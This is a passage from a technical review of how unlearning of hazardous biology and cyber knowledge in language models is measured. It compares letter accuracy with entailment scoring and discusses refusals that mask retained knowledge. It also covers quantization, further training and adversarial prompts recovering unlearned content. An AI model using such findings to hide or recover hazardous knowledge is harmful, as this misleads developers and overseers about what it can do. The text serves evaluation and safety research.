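The entailment score uses the same DeBERTa classifier as Yuan and colleagues, with the model's answer as the premise. The paper describes the reference inconsistently, in one place as the original model's own response and in another as the correct answer from the test. Only the second description fits the results, because the original model scored 70% and would have scored close to 100% if it had been compared with its own responses.

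### Accuracy against entailment

The table gives entailment scores for the original model and five of the treated models. The margins come from the standard-error formula for 1,273 questions and cover chance variation between questions, but not the judge's mistakes. The accuracies in the last column come from other people's tests of the same base model or of models treated with the same method.

| Model | Entailment score | 95% margin (points) | Accuracy in the same study | Accuracy in other tests |
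|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | ±2.5 | – | 70% to 73.2% |
| NPO | 2% | ±0.8 | 28% | 26.8% |
| IDK+AP | 7% | ±1.4 | – | 35.2% |
| RMU | 16% | ±2.0 | 27% | 26% to 28.1% |
| DPO | 24% | ±2.3 | – | – |
| ELM | 38% | ±2.7 | – | 24% |

NPO and RMU provide the clearest comparison. Their accuracies differ by one point, which chance could easily explain, and both are close to the 25% expected from guessing. But RMU's entailment score is eight times NPO's, a difference that a developer who saw only the accuracies would miss. Fan and colleagues use this pair to argue that testers need both scores.

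Both entailment scores are lower than the accuracies, so they don't make unlearning look less complete. Fan and colleagues instead argue that accuracy overstates success because a wrong letter looks like a fact cleanly removed, when the model may have lost the ability to answer at all. In their printed example, the NPO and RMU models choose the same wrong letter. When asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeats one meaningless string, and the RMU model produces a few grammatical words unrelated to the question.

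The methods that act on predictions generally did best on both scores. Fan and colleagues write that DPO had the best entailment result among the methods that act on the reply, but in their own table DPO scored 24% and IDK+AP 7%, and lower is better. The gap is about twelve times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. DPO is the better compromise once utility counts, which may be what they meant.

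The accuracies for NPO and IDK+AP in the last column come from a LessWrong post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, whose author tested models released by Fan and colleagues' research group. The NPO model's accuracy on WMDP biology is within about a point of the study's figure, but it scored 54.6% on MMLU, where the study reports 46%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a gap of almost nine points must come from a different version of the model or a different way of testing it. The 35.2% for IDK+AP may therefore not belong to the exact model that scored 7% on entailment. The released models come with little information to check this against. The page for one of the collection's eight items, OPTML Group's *NPO-ILU-WMDP-llama3-8b-instruct*, has no model card or scores.

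Two versions of the same method can differ widely, as with ELM. Che and colleagues saved eight versions of each model during training and reported the one with the best balance between forgetting and general ability. Their ELM model had an accuracy of 24%, the lowest of their eight methods. Fan and colleagues count ELM among the methods that act on the reply, which they found left accuracy noticeably higher than the others did. The 24% and 38% figures come from different models, so comparing them doesn't prove that an ELM model fails multiple-choice questions but still reveals the knowledge in written answers.

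### What happens to the letters

Fan and colleagues compared the logits of the four answer letters with those of the four tokens with the highest logits to find out how NPO and RMU reach the same accuracy.

In the NPO model, the logits for all four answer letters were nearly equal and close to zero. The top tokens were meaningless and had much higher logits than in the original model. The RMU model's pattern was closer to the original's, but the order of the letters had changed.

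A logit near zero has no meaning by itself, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. What counts is how far a letter lies below its competitors, as the formula for the probability of a letter $L$ makes plain:

$$\pi_\theta(L\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_L}}{\sum_{v}e^{z_v}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The invented numbers below illustrate the three models on the beekeeping question about the queen larva's food, where option B is royal jelly. The last column counts only the five tokens in the row.

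| Model | A | B | C | D | Best other token | Letter recorded | Chance of writing any letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 24 | 18 | 17 | 15 | B | over 99.9% |
| After NPO | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 35 | C | about 3 in 10¹⁵ |
| After RMU | 19 | 20 | 17 | 21 | 20 | D | 81% |

Letter scoring records C for the NPO model and D for the RMU model, and treats both as ordinary wrong answers. But the NPO model would never write C, because its first token and most of what followed would be nonsense.

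This explains both of NPO's scores. The letters are almost tied, so tiny differences determine which one is chosen, and accuracy ends up near chance. The written answer contains nothing that could entail the reference, so the entailment score is near zero. Neither score shows whether the model has lost the fact about royal jelly, because the output of a model that can't produce a sentence isn't evidence either way.

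The near-tie also means that the letter bias Liao and colleagues found after GradDiff could affect NPO's accuracy. Reordering the options would show whether the NPO model has this bias.

The logits suggest that RMU causes a more limited change. The answer letters are still among the likely next tokens, and the model responds to a multiple-choice question roughly as usual but ranks a different letter first. The new ranking could still contain information about the right answer, for instance if the correct letter often came second. Li and colleagues' probe of RMU models did little better than chance, which is some evidence against this, although they tested different base models.

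### The price in utility

In the study, NPO scores 46% on MMLU and RMU scores 60%, a large difference of 14 points. Fan and colleagues nevertheless describe the two methods as comparable in multiple-choice utility and say they differ on written tasks. Their multiple-choice figure averages MMLU, TruthfulQA and MathQA, and the other two tests may narrow the gap.

The difference between RMU and NPO looks even larger after the correction for guessing. Che and colleagues give the original model an MMLU score of 64%, which the correction turns into 52% of answers known. It lowers the RMU model's score from 60% to 47% and the NPO model's from 46% to 28%. The model therefore lost about a tenth of what MMLU measures under RMU and nearly half under NPO. A careful reader of the multiple-choice results alone would have noticed a problem with NPO, but not how severe it was.

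The NPO model did much worse than the RMU model in written tasks. The LessWrong post describes the released NPO model as incoherent whatever the input. Such a model would score about 2% on entailment for questions on any subject, so the NPO model's 2% doesn't measure its knowledge of hazardous biology.

Che and colleagues report the same problem in other models. On their MT-Bench scale, the original model gets 0.78 and the lowest possible score is 0.10.

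| Method | WMDP biology accuracy | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 64% | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 52% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 54% | 0.12 |
| RMU | 26% | 59% | 0.68 |
| RR | 26% | 61% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 59% | 0.76 |

All five treated models score within four points of each other on WMDP, but two can barely hold a conversation. Che and colleagues note that GradDiff and TAR often struggled with basic fluency. MMLU scores reflect part of this damage but make it look moderate. Fan and colleagues also found that TAR did much worse than RMU on written utility, which they interpret as a trade-off for robust forgetting.

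GradDiff's results also depend heavily on the training run. The version in the LessWrong post scored 26.4% on WMDP biology and 24.9% on MMLU, no better than guessing on either benchmark. The version that Che and colleagues tested still scored 52% on MMLU. Saying that GradDiff reduces WMDP accuracy to chance is true of both versions, but it hides how much more general ability the first one lost.

Among the methods that act on the reply, DPO kept GSM8K and IFEval scores comparable to the original model's. Its MMLU score was no better than those of the methods acting on predictions, and Fan and colleagues argue that this is why earlier researchers saw no advantage in it. IDK+AP lost far more utility than DPO, which they attribute to a training loss that strongly encourages refusals. They had some success training with DPO for a few epochs before IDK+AP. The resulting model kept more utility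 and still forgot the targeted knowledge.

Fan and colleagues rank methods by averaging accuracy and entailment into one forgetting figure and the two kinds of utility into another. Weighing both figures, they place methods that act on activations first, those that act on the reply second and those that act on predictions last. RMU, DPO and SimNPO rank highest in their respective families.

The forgetting average is a doubtful measure because it combines a multiple-choice score, which is about 25% for a model that is guessing, with an entailment score, which is zero for a model that produces gibberish. Lower counts as better, so NPO, at 15%, ranks ahead of RMU, at 21.5%, because NPO produces text that no judge could accept. Only the utility average reverses that ranking, so a developer who published the forgetting average alone would favor methods that break the model.

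### A second base model

Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Qwen2.5-14B after | Accuracy | Entailment score | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 36% | 28% | 0% |
| RMU | 32% | 34% | 90% |

The model forgot more after RMU than after NPO when measured by accuracy, but less when measured by entailment. If the two results are treated as independent, the four-point difference in accuracy is about twice its standard error and the six-point difference in entailment about three times, so neither is overwhelming. The difference in the GSM8K column is much clearer, since the model solved none of the primary-school problems after NPO and nine out of ten after RMU.

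Anyone who relied on entailment would have chosen the NPO model. Accuracy favours the model that still works in this pair, but only by luck, because letter scoring doesn't measure whether a model can do arithmetic or write a sentence.

The results for Qwen also differ from those for Llama in a way that the logit analysis doesn't predict. If NPO lowers entailment by making a model write nonsense, and the Qwen model is too damaged to solve a single problem, its entailment score should again be near zero, but it was 28%. A model that damaged can hardly be recalling specialised biology for more than a quarter of the questions, so some of its correct answers must have another source.

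### The options in the prompt

To get usable answers from unlearned models, Fan and colleagues placed two worked examples before each question, with short answers in the style of "C. tiger". An appendix to the first version of the study explains that this was meant to keep the model's reply within the options A to D, so that the NLI classifier could label it reliably. The revised version no longer includes this explanation, but it still uses two examples, and its printed prompt still lists the options. The released code doesn't clarify how the models were prompted for the entailment score. Its README, in OPTML Group's *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, has commands for further training and for adversarial prompts but none for computing that score.

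If the options stayed in the prompt throughout, the entailment test measures whether the model can pick the right option and copy it out, rather than whether it can answer an open-ended question. For the question about queen larvae, where option B is royal jelly, a working model outputs "B. royal jelly", and the NLI classifier compares that with "royal jelly".

The original model's scores support the same conclusion. It scored 70% on entailment and 70% to 73% on multiple-choice tests run by others. It would be surprising if an eight-billion-parameter model could recall specialised answers unaided about as often as it recognised them in a list of four.

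RMU's entailment score of 16% need not show any surviving knowledge, though Fan and colleagues don't draw this inference. They treat a higher entailment score as a sign that the model can still produce the correct information, which would make RMU's 16% a sign of surviving knowledge. But a model that knew nothing and copied an option at random would be right 25% of the time, or score 23.5% with the imperfect judge assumed earlier. RMU's score is below both figures by far more than chance variation would explain.

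Leaving the judge's errors aside, and assuming that only a copied option can earn credit, the score is a product:

$$\text{ES}\approx q\times a$$

Here $q$ is the share of answers that name one of the options, and $a$ is the share of those answers that are right. Models with very different values of $q$ and $a$ could produce RMU's 16%.

| Answers that name an option | Of those, correct | Entailment score | What it would suggest |
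|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16% | 16% | The model avoids correct answers |
| 64% | 25% | 16% | The model copies at random, when it copies at all |
| 40% | 40% | 16% | Some knowledge, or clues in the options |
| 20% | 80% | 16% | Substantial knowledge behind mostly broken output |

The published score can't distinguish these, but the multiple-choice result gives some indication. If the RMU model is right about as often when it copies an option as when the tester reads its letter logits, then $a$ is about 27%, and $q$ is roughly the entailment score divided by that accuracy.

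| Model | Entailment ÷ accuracy | Estimated share of answers that name an option |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 70 ÷ 70 to 73 | 96% to 100% |
| Llama, RMU | 16 ÷ 27 | 59% |
| Llama, NPO | 2 ÷ 28 | 7% |
| Qwen, RMU | 34 ÷ 32 | 106%, so nearly all |
| Qwen, NPO | 28 ÷ 36 | 78% |

(The figure above 100% is possible because both scores have sampling error and the judge makes mistakes.)

On this reading, the eightfold gap between RMU and NPO on Llama comes from how often each model still answers in the required form. This reading also explains the odd Qwen result. The NPO model there could no longer work through a word problem, which takes many tokens of coherent text, but it could still copy a few words from the prompt. Copying at random would account for most of its 28%.

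The estimate depends on an assumption that could easily be wrong. A model might write intelligible answers mainly to questions it knows well, as Doshi and Cooper Stickland's results for other unlearned models suggest, and then $a$ would be higher and $q$ lower. Either random copying or surviving knowledge could explain the data. Counting the answers that name an option and checking how many of those are right would decide between them.

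Scores above 25% aren't reliable evidence of hazardous knowledge either. ELM's 38% is well above the 25% expected from copying an option at random. But O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, though smaller and trained differently, scored about 40% on multiple choice, so ELM's score may not all come from knowledge that unlearning failed to remove. DPO's 24% is also hard to interpret, because a model trained to refuse may decline many questions and answer the rest well.

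Fan and colleagues compared three judges on the written answers, which helps guard against the quirks of a single classifier but can't show how the model arrived at an answer. All three judges score the same text, and "B. royal jelly" is correct whether the model recalled it, worked it out from the options or picked it at random.

The main criticism of multiple choice still holds. Letter scoring did not distinguish a model that could still write from one that couldn't, while their written answers made the difference obvious. The results don't establish how much hazardous biology each model could recall for a user who supplied no answer options.

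### Compression, attacks and limits

A model that produces nonsense can also appear robust. Fan and colleagues found that models treated with GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO resisted adversarial prompts designed to get around unlearning better than those treated with RMU or RR. They suggest that the first group may simply be too damaged to reveal anything.

They make a similar point about quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A heavily compressed model can lose general ability and then fail on hazardous questions along with everything else. Going from full precision to four bits lowered the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 27% to 26% and its MMLU score from 60% to 56%, so the small drop on WMDP is not a sign of better forgetting. The NPO model's scores stayed at 28% and 46%. Compression did undo forgetting in a different setting. After a model unlearned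 the Harry Potter books from MUSE with NPO, compressing it to four bits raised its score for remembered content from 2.1 to 30.3 out of 100.

Both scores rise again when someone trains the unlearned models further, whether on forget texts or on unrelated tasks.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might behave differently from the twelve they tested, and that their adversarial prompts cover only some of the ways to attack a model through its input. They also relied heavily on automatic measures, which may miss subtler model behavior, and they recommend adding human evaluation. For the entailment results, people could read the RMU model's answers and separate those that copy an option from those that are nonsense.

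## Refusals: why a model may pick the right letter and decline to answer

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to answer, either by saying it won't ("I can't help with that") or by claiming not to know. A model is ignorant if nothing inside it favours the right answer over the wrong ones. An ignorant model may refuse or make an error, which is a false answer. A model that knows the answer may also refuse, and either model may say "I don't know".

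The table shows how the two measures score four hypothetical models asked what worker bees feed a queen larva. The models gave their written answers without seeing the options.

| Model | Written answer | Letter scoring | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows and answers | "Worker bees feed it royal jelly." | correct | entailed |
| Knows and refuses | "I don't know." | usually correct | not entailed |
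| Ignorant and refuses | "I don't know." | correct a quarter of the time | not entailed |
| Ignorant and guesses | "Worker bees feed it honey." | correct a quarter of the time | not entailed |

Letter scoring always records one of the four letters, so it can't register a refusal. Entailment scoring marks a refusal as "not entailed", like any other failure. High accuracy with a low entailment score therefore suggests that a model knows the answer but refuses to give it, although a model that can recognise the answer but not recall it would get the same scores. Someone has to read the replies to tell the two cases apart.

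### Demanding a letter

Ordinary chat models can show the same split without any unlearning. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave all 3,668 WMDP questions to two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They asked each question once with its four options and an instruction to output only a letter, and once on its own.

Some questions made no sense without their options, so the researchers rewrote them, for example by changing "Which of the following genes" to "What genes". They changed 394 of the 1,273 biology questions (31%), 176 of the 408 chemistry questions (43%) and 260 of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions (13%). A rewritten question may have more correct answers than the original, which would make written answers hard to mark. The researchers searched the answers only for refusal phrases such as "I cannot", so their results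 don't show how many questions the models could answer correctly without options.

They sampled ten written answers per question from Llama and eight from Qwen. About 10% of Llama's answers and just over 1% of Qwen's were refusals, so most WMDP questions rarely trigger a refusal. They then sorted the questions into three groups by how often Llama refused to answer: never, one to five times out of ten, or six or more times. For Qwen, they used only two groups, questions it had refused at least once and questions it had never refused.

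When the options were shown, the researchers counted a refusal whenever the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was not A, B, C or D. Unlike letter scoring, this rule could have detected refusals, but there were almost none, even on questions that Llama usually refused in the open version. Refusal in the open version did not predict a wrong letter, since accuracy was about as high on those questions as on the ones Llama never refused, and higher in several subjects. Some of the correct letters probably came from clues in the options, however.

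Models refuse less often on multiple-choice questions because they are told to reply with a letter, not because they are shown the options. Epifantsev and colleagues tested this on 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly in multiple choice. They measured the probability that its reply would start with "I", which opened 99.5% of its refusals and only 1.7% of its other replies. When the prompt contained the question and options but no instruction, this probability was about 0.5. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Adding a sentence that only introduced a multiple-choice question left the probability of "I" between 0.34 and 0.52. Three wordings gave similar results, and Qwen behaved the same way.

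An entailment test that shows the options but lets the model write freely may therefore produce many refusals. Fan and colleagues' worked examples, which give answers in the form "C. tiger", might prevent some refusals by implying that the model must give a letter, but Epifantsev and colleagues didn't test such examples.

### What happens inside the model

Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens to see at which layers each model's reply forms. A tuned lens is a set of small trained translators that use the activations at each layer to estimate which token the model would predict. When the prompt required a letter, the probability of the correct one jumped in the middle layers, between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between 22 and 25 in Qwen. The jump was the same whether or not the model usually refused the question, and the probability of the refusal token stayed near zero throughout.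 In the open version, the refusal token's probability rose gradually, starting at about layer 11 in Llama and layer 16 in Qwen.

They also measured how closely the activations matched a refusal direction, which is the difference between the average activation on prompts the model refused and on prompts it answered:

$$\mathbf{r}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\mathbf{h}(x)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathbf{h}(x)$$

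Here $R$ is the set of refused prompts, $N$ the set of answered prompts, and $\mathbf{h}(x)$ the activation at one layer. The prompts came from BeaverTails, a separate safety dataset. The table gives the cosine similarity between $\mathbf{r}$ and Llama's activations at layer 11, where 1 means the two point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Prompt | Similarity to the refusal direction |
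|---|---|
| Harmless control questions | about 0.03 |
| Usually refused WMDP questions, letter demanded | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| The same WMDP questions, open version | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Harmful reference prompts | about 0.34 |

The similarity is about a third as high when the prompt demands a letter, almost as low as for the harmless questions. Removing the refusal direction from the activations hardly changed which letter Llama chose, so the direction doesn't seem to encode the answer. In Qwen, the difference had the same sign, but all the values were close to zero and there were only 67 refused questions. Epifantsev and colleagues treat the Qwen result as suggestive.

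Finally, they tested whether choosing a letter suppresses the refusal. They disabled the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that contributed most to the answer letters. On questions that Llama usually refused in the open version, the correct letter's probability fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, while the refusal token's rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

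This is causal evidence that the two responses compete, but the effect is small, and Llama still strongly preferred the correct letter. The disabled heads are in layers 24 to 31, well after the jump in the middle layers, so disabling them doesn't affect that earlier jump. In Qwen, the preference for the letter was harder to weaken, and refusals didn't return. Epifantsev and colleagues limit their causal claim to Llama.

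### From ordinary models to unlearned ones

The study did not include an unlearned model, so applying its findings to rejection-based unlearning is a plausible inference rather than a tested result. It is plausible because IDK training pairs open questions with refusals and includes no examples of declining when a prompt requires a letter. But "I don't know" learned from a forget set may work differently inside the model from a refusal learned in safety training. The entailment scores of DPO, IDK+AP and ELM can't show whether it does, because they don't separate refusals from other failures.

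*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from tests of nine unlearning methods on WMDP biology with Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. After IDK+AP, the model refused many written questions but kept high multiple-choice accuracy, which the paper calls masked knowledge.

They also added a fifth option, "I don't know", so that a model could decline by choosing a letter. Their own method, ReVa, produced a model that refused 60.9% of the written questions but chose "I don't know" on only 7.2% of the multiple-choice questions, less than the 20% expected from choosing at random.

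A model can also choose "I don't know" without expressing doubt. Models treated with NPO and similar methods often chose it when it was always option E, but they chose E about as often when its text was "I like the weather in California". Once Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the sentence about the weather 17.7% of the time, both close to chance.

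*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of a model refusing to answer while its knowledge is intact. Chen, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles images as well as text, on photographs and biographies of invented people, then told it to answer "I don't know" to 120 questions. It did so every time. When they forced it to give a letter, it was right on 43.3% of the questions, compared with 64.2% without the instruction to refuse.

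The weights were the same in both cases, so the model had lost no knowledge. The instruction still lowered its forced-letter score by 21 points, though the score remained well above chance. Even a forced-letter score can therefore understate what a refusing model knows.

### Whether refusal counts as unlearning

Some researchers hold that a model has not unlearned an answer it can still recognise. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that refuses may keep recoverable knowledge in its internal activations, even when tests of its output indicate that unlearning succeeded. This view defines unlearning as removing knowledge from the model, regardless of what it outputs. That definition fits the usual ideal of a model that never saw the forget set, but it is a choice, and a developer may have a narrower aim.

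It also assumes that correct letters reveal knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues' models, trained on filtered text, scored about 40% on the full biology test, so a refusing model that scores 35% may know nothing relevant. Peleg and colleagues say that no true standard of ignorance exists, because training a model from scratch on text that provably excludes a subject costs too much. O'Brien and colleagues came close to doing this for biology, but their result is a baseline only for models like theirs, so for most models nobody knows exactly what score starts to indicate knowledge.

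The remaining premise is that knowledge left in the weights can do harm, which depends on whether anyone can get it out.

Others judge unlearning by what the model tells a user. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) want the model to refuse clearly rather than give misinformation or hallucinate. They prompt a model to behave as if it had never known the subject, then train a copy to produce similar logits for the most likely next tokens without the prompt. This puts the refusal into the weights, so a user can't remove it by deleting the prompt. The training needs only questions, so the developer doesn't have to collect hazardous answers. But, as with IDK training, the model may still retain the hazardous knowledge.

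The case for judging a model by its output assumes that users gain little from a model that only picks letters. That holds for a user who has no idea what to feed a queen larva and so can't list royal jelly as an option, but one who has narrowed the choice to royal jelly or pollen can learn the answer from a single letter. The letter is also output, so a test of refusals should include multiple-choice questions even when models are judged only by their output.

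Refusals must also hold when the question is asked again. Gu and colleagues tested this by asking again after each refusal. A model treated with RMU and then trained to say "I don't know" refused 63.4% of questions the first time but only 26.2% both times. A developer who asked each question only once would have greatly overestimated the protection that refusals gave.

Which side is right depends largely on who has access to the weights. If a company serves the model over the internet, consistent refusals in both formats may be enough. They could also add to ordinary safety training, since Llama refused only about a tenth of the time on WMDP. If anyone can download the weights, the developer needs evidence that the knowledge was erased, and a model that recognizes correct answers more often than one without the knowledge would is evidence against erasure.

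### Forgetting and saying so

Recent methods try to remove the knowledge and teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. Gu and colleagues call this honest unlearning. They want the model to keep its general abilities and consistently acknowledge that it lacks the forgotten knowledge. They count made-up answers as dishonest. An unlearned model could therefore closely match TOFU's reference model, which often makes up fluent wrong answers, and still fail the honesty test.

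ReVa starts with a model already trained with RMU or a similar method. It trains the model further with almost the same objective as RMU, but replaces the random vector with a refusal direction taken from 20 prompts that the RMU model refused. The table gives refusal rates on written WMDP biology questions. BLUR is another method that disturbs internal activations.

| Model | Refused when first asked | Refused both times | Share of refusals that held |
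|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 14% |
| RMU, then IDK training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 75% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 98% |

ReVa makes refusals much more stable than IDK training does. However, stable refusals don't show that a model lacks the knowledge, because a model with all its knowledge intact could refuse every time. Gu and colleagues call stability necessary but not sufficient, and they also check that multiple-choice accuracy is close to 25%.

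Chen and colleagues train a model to forget and to refuse at the same time. One part of their method uses an objective like NPO's to lower the probability of only the words in a sentence that contain the answer, such as a person's name. Another part trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has been told it knows nothing about the person. They block the forgotten words in the copy's predictions so that the model doesn't relearn them. A third part preserves the model's answers about other people.

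They then removed one part at a time. GPT-4o-mini rated the refusals from 0 to 5.

| Training | Forced-letter accuracy | Quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 15.8% | 4.42 |
| Without lowering the answer's probability | 50.0% | 4.10 |
| Without refusal training | 58.3% | 1.09 |

Refusal training alone taught the model to decline but left it able to recognise half the answers, which supports the view that refusal can hide knowledge. More surprisingly, lowering the answer's probability without refusal training reduced accuracy only from 64.2% to 58.3%. Forgetting therefore depended on both parts, which do not divide neatly into one that erases knowledge and one that produces refusals.

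The full method's accuracy of 15.8% is below chance, which might mean the model was avoiding correct answers. Chen and colleagues checked this by moving each option through all four positions. The unlearned model then averaged 27.7%, compared with 56.0% for the original model, so it no longer seemed to favour or avoid the correct answers.

They also propose a score for honest refusal, which gives credit only if the model refuses a question and then picks the wrong letter when forced to choose:

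$$\text{honest refusal}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{refuses question } i \text{ and forced letter is wrong}\right]$$

The idea is sensible, but the score barely separates the full method from a model that was only told to refuse. The full method scores 58.3 and the refusal-only model 56.7, a difference of two questions out of 120. A model that always refuses gets credit for every question it can't answer by letter, even if it has unlearned nothing. The full method loses credit because only 70% of its replies used the exact words "I don't know." Reporting the refusal rate and the forced-letter accuracy separately would be more informative.

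After unlearning, a model can also refuse questions it should still answer. When Chen and colleagues left out the part of the method that protects other people's profiles, the model refused every question about those people. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to answer "No idea" on forgotten topics, and tests it on 400 questions about neighbouring topics, each in ten wordings. Refusals and repeated refusal words made up 4.2% of the answers. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions but 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. An average over all retained questions can therefore hide a high refusal rate near one forgotten topic.

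Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, keep the refusal outside the weights. They argue that erasure alone often leaves a model writing gibberish or false answers, while refusal alone leaves the knowledge available. Their method relies on free energy, a number computed from the logits $z_v$ of all the tokens in the vocabulary:

$$E=-T\log\sum_v e^{z_v/T}$$

$T$ is a fixed temperature. Yang and colleagues interpret low energy as a sign that the model has a confident answer, and high energy as a sign that it has none. They train the model to have high energy on the forget set and low energy on the retain set. At inference, separate software computes the energy of each answer and replaces the answer with a prepared refusal if the energy is above a threshold.

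On TOFU, this check detected all the forgotten questions. An LLM judge rated the language quality of the replies to them at 8.7, compared with 0.3 for RMU, although prepared refusals were bound to read better than damaged output. On WMDP biology, Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 25.7%, almost the same as with RMU (25.6%). MMLU accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 49.4% for RMU, but each figure has a stated margin of about 2.5 points.

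High energy alone is weak evidence of erasure. Subtracting the same number from every logit raises the energy by that number but leaves every prediction unchanged, so a model could in principle pass the energy test without forgetting anything. The fall in WMDP accuracy suggests that the training did more than shift every logit equally. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the refusal check and use any knowledge the training failed to erase.

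## Running and reading both scores on the same questions

O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 52.8% with the options shown and 36.3% with them hidden. The first figure covers 1,273 questions and the second 1,076, so part of the gap could come from the choice of questions. A laboratory can rule this out by asking the model each question with and without its options and recording the two results together.

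### Choosing and rewriting the questions

Some questions don't make sense without their options, such as "Which of the following do honeybees collect?" *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) includes a prompt for finding them with a language model. A question fails if it refers to the options, asks for the best of several answers, has an answer that depends entirely on the choices given, or refers to a figure or table among the options.

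A plain text search takes less work but removes more questions. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) dropped every question that mentioned its options or didn't end in a full stop or question mark. This left 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They acknowledge that the search probably removed some questions that would have worked without their options.

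Rewriting saves many of these questions. Epifantsev and colleagues used it to keep all of WMDP and have released their version, which a laboratory can start from. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) sorts more than 38,000 exam questions by the change each needs, and its changes cover 68% of them. Some of the changed questions still have the model pick the true statements from a list, a format that suits an exam but doesn't test unaided recall.

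A rewritten question can have more correct answers than the original. If nectar was the only correct option in the honeybee question, "What do honeybees collect?" also allows pollen, water and resin, and a judge that has only "nectar" as its reference would mark those wrong. The tester can accept every true answer, or narrow the question to "What sugary liquid do honeybees collect from flowers?", which gives part of the answer away. A specialist should decide how to handle such cases before anyone tests a model.

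Dropping questions reduces precision only slightly. With 1,076 biology questions instead of 1,273, the margin of error around 25% grows from 2.4 to 2.6 percentage points. The more serious problem is that it changes the kind of knowledge tested, because it tends to remove questions about the most likely cause or the exception and keep those with a single named fact as the answer. The score would then understate the remaining knowledge of a model that could no longer recall names but could still weigh alternatives. The tester can check for this by comparing how far letter accuracy fell on the kept and the dropped questions.

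In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) read 128 of the WMDP cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them harmless, including one on the command that changes a file's permissions. A method that removed only hazardous knowledge would not affect the model's answers to these 20. If their model guessed on the other 108 questions and did as well on these 20 as it originally did on the whole test (58%), it would score 30%. If it got all 20 right, it would score 37%. Testers should therefore mark the harmless questions in advance and report their scores separately.

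### Writing new questions from the forget texts

Easley and Farquhar also made a set of open questions from WMDP's cybersecurity texts. Many of the documents were copies of GitHub pages with at most three useful sentences among the menus and buttons. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, estimated how likely each document was to contain anything useful, and they discarded those below 85%. Flash then wrote three to five questions with answers for each remaining document. Some questions made no sense without the document, such as one about what "this function" returns, so they used Flash again to filter the questions.

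The resulting questions are cleaner than the raw texts, but Flash both wrote and filtered them, so errors it can't detect could remain. Questions from the same document also overlap in content, so a thousand questions from 250 documents provide less evidence than a thousand from separate documents. A random split can also put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets, which splitting by document avoids.

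A paired test needs WMDP's own questions, because new ones may cover different knowledge. Hu and colleagues estimated that the cybersecurity texts teach the answers to only a small share of the benchmark's questions.

Easley and Farquhar scored the model on their questions by cross-entropy instead of judging written answers. Cross-entropy rises as the model gives the reference answer a lower probability. They measured multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP itself. The table shows the changes for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

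| Method | Letter accuracy, WMDP cybersecurity | Cross-entropy, unwanted answers | Cross-entropy, harmless computing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | −1.1 points | +35.5 | +1.9 |
| RMU | −24.0 points | +1.7 | 0.0 |

GradDiff looks far more thorough than RMU by cross-entropy, but far less thorough by letter accuracy. After GradDiff, the model gives the reference wording almost no probability, but only a written answer can show whether it would produce nonsense, a refusal or the right answer in other words.

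O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts in the biology forget set, under stricter conditions. Experts had to be able to answer each question without the abstract, and non-experts should find it hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The first condition excludes questions like the one about "this function". The others make the questions suitable for an open-book test, in which the model also receives the abstract.

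### Collecting and labelling the answers

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber identify two obstacles to replacing multiple choice with short written answers: finding questions that can be converted to that format, and scoring the answers. They think both can be overcome. Once a laboratory has chosen its questions, it could proceed as follows.

1. Ask the open version in a fresh conversation, with the options hidden. If the model has already seen them, it can copy one.
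2. Fix the answer format with two or three harmless examples in full sentences, such as "Bees seal gaps with propolis." Use no letters in the examples, and leave the model free to say that it doesn't know. Give the original, unlearned and reference models the same prompt and length limit. Epifantsev and colleagues allowed 256 tokens.
3. Collect one greedy answer for the paired comparison and ten or more sampled answers to look for rare leaks.
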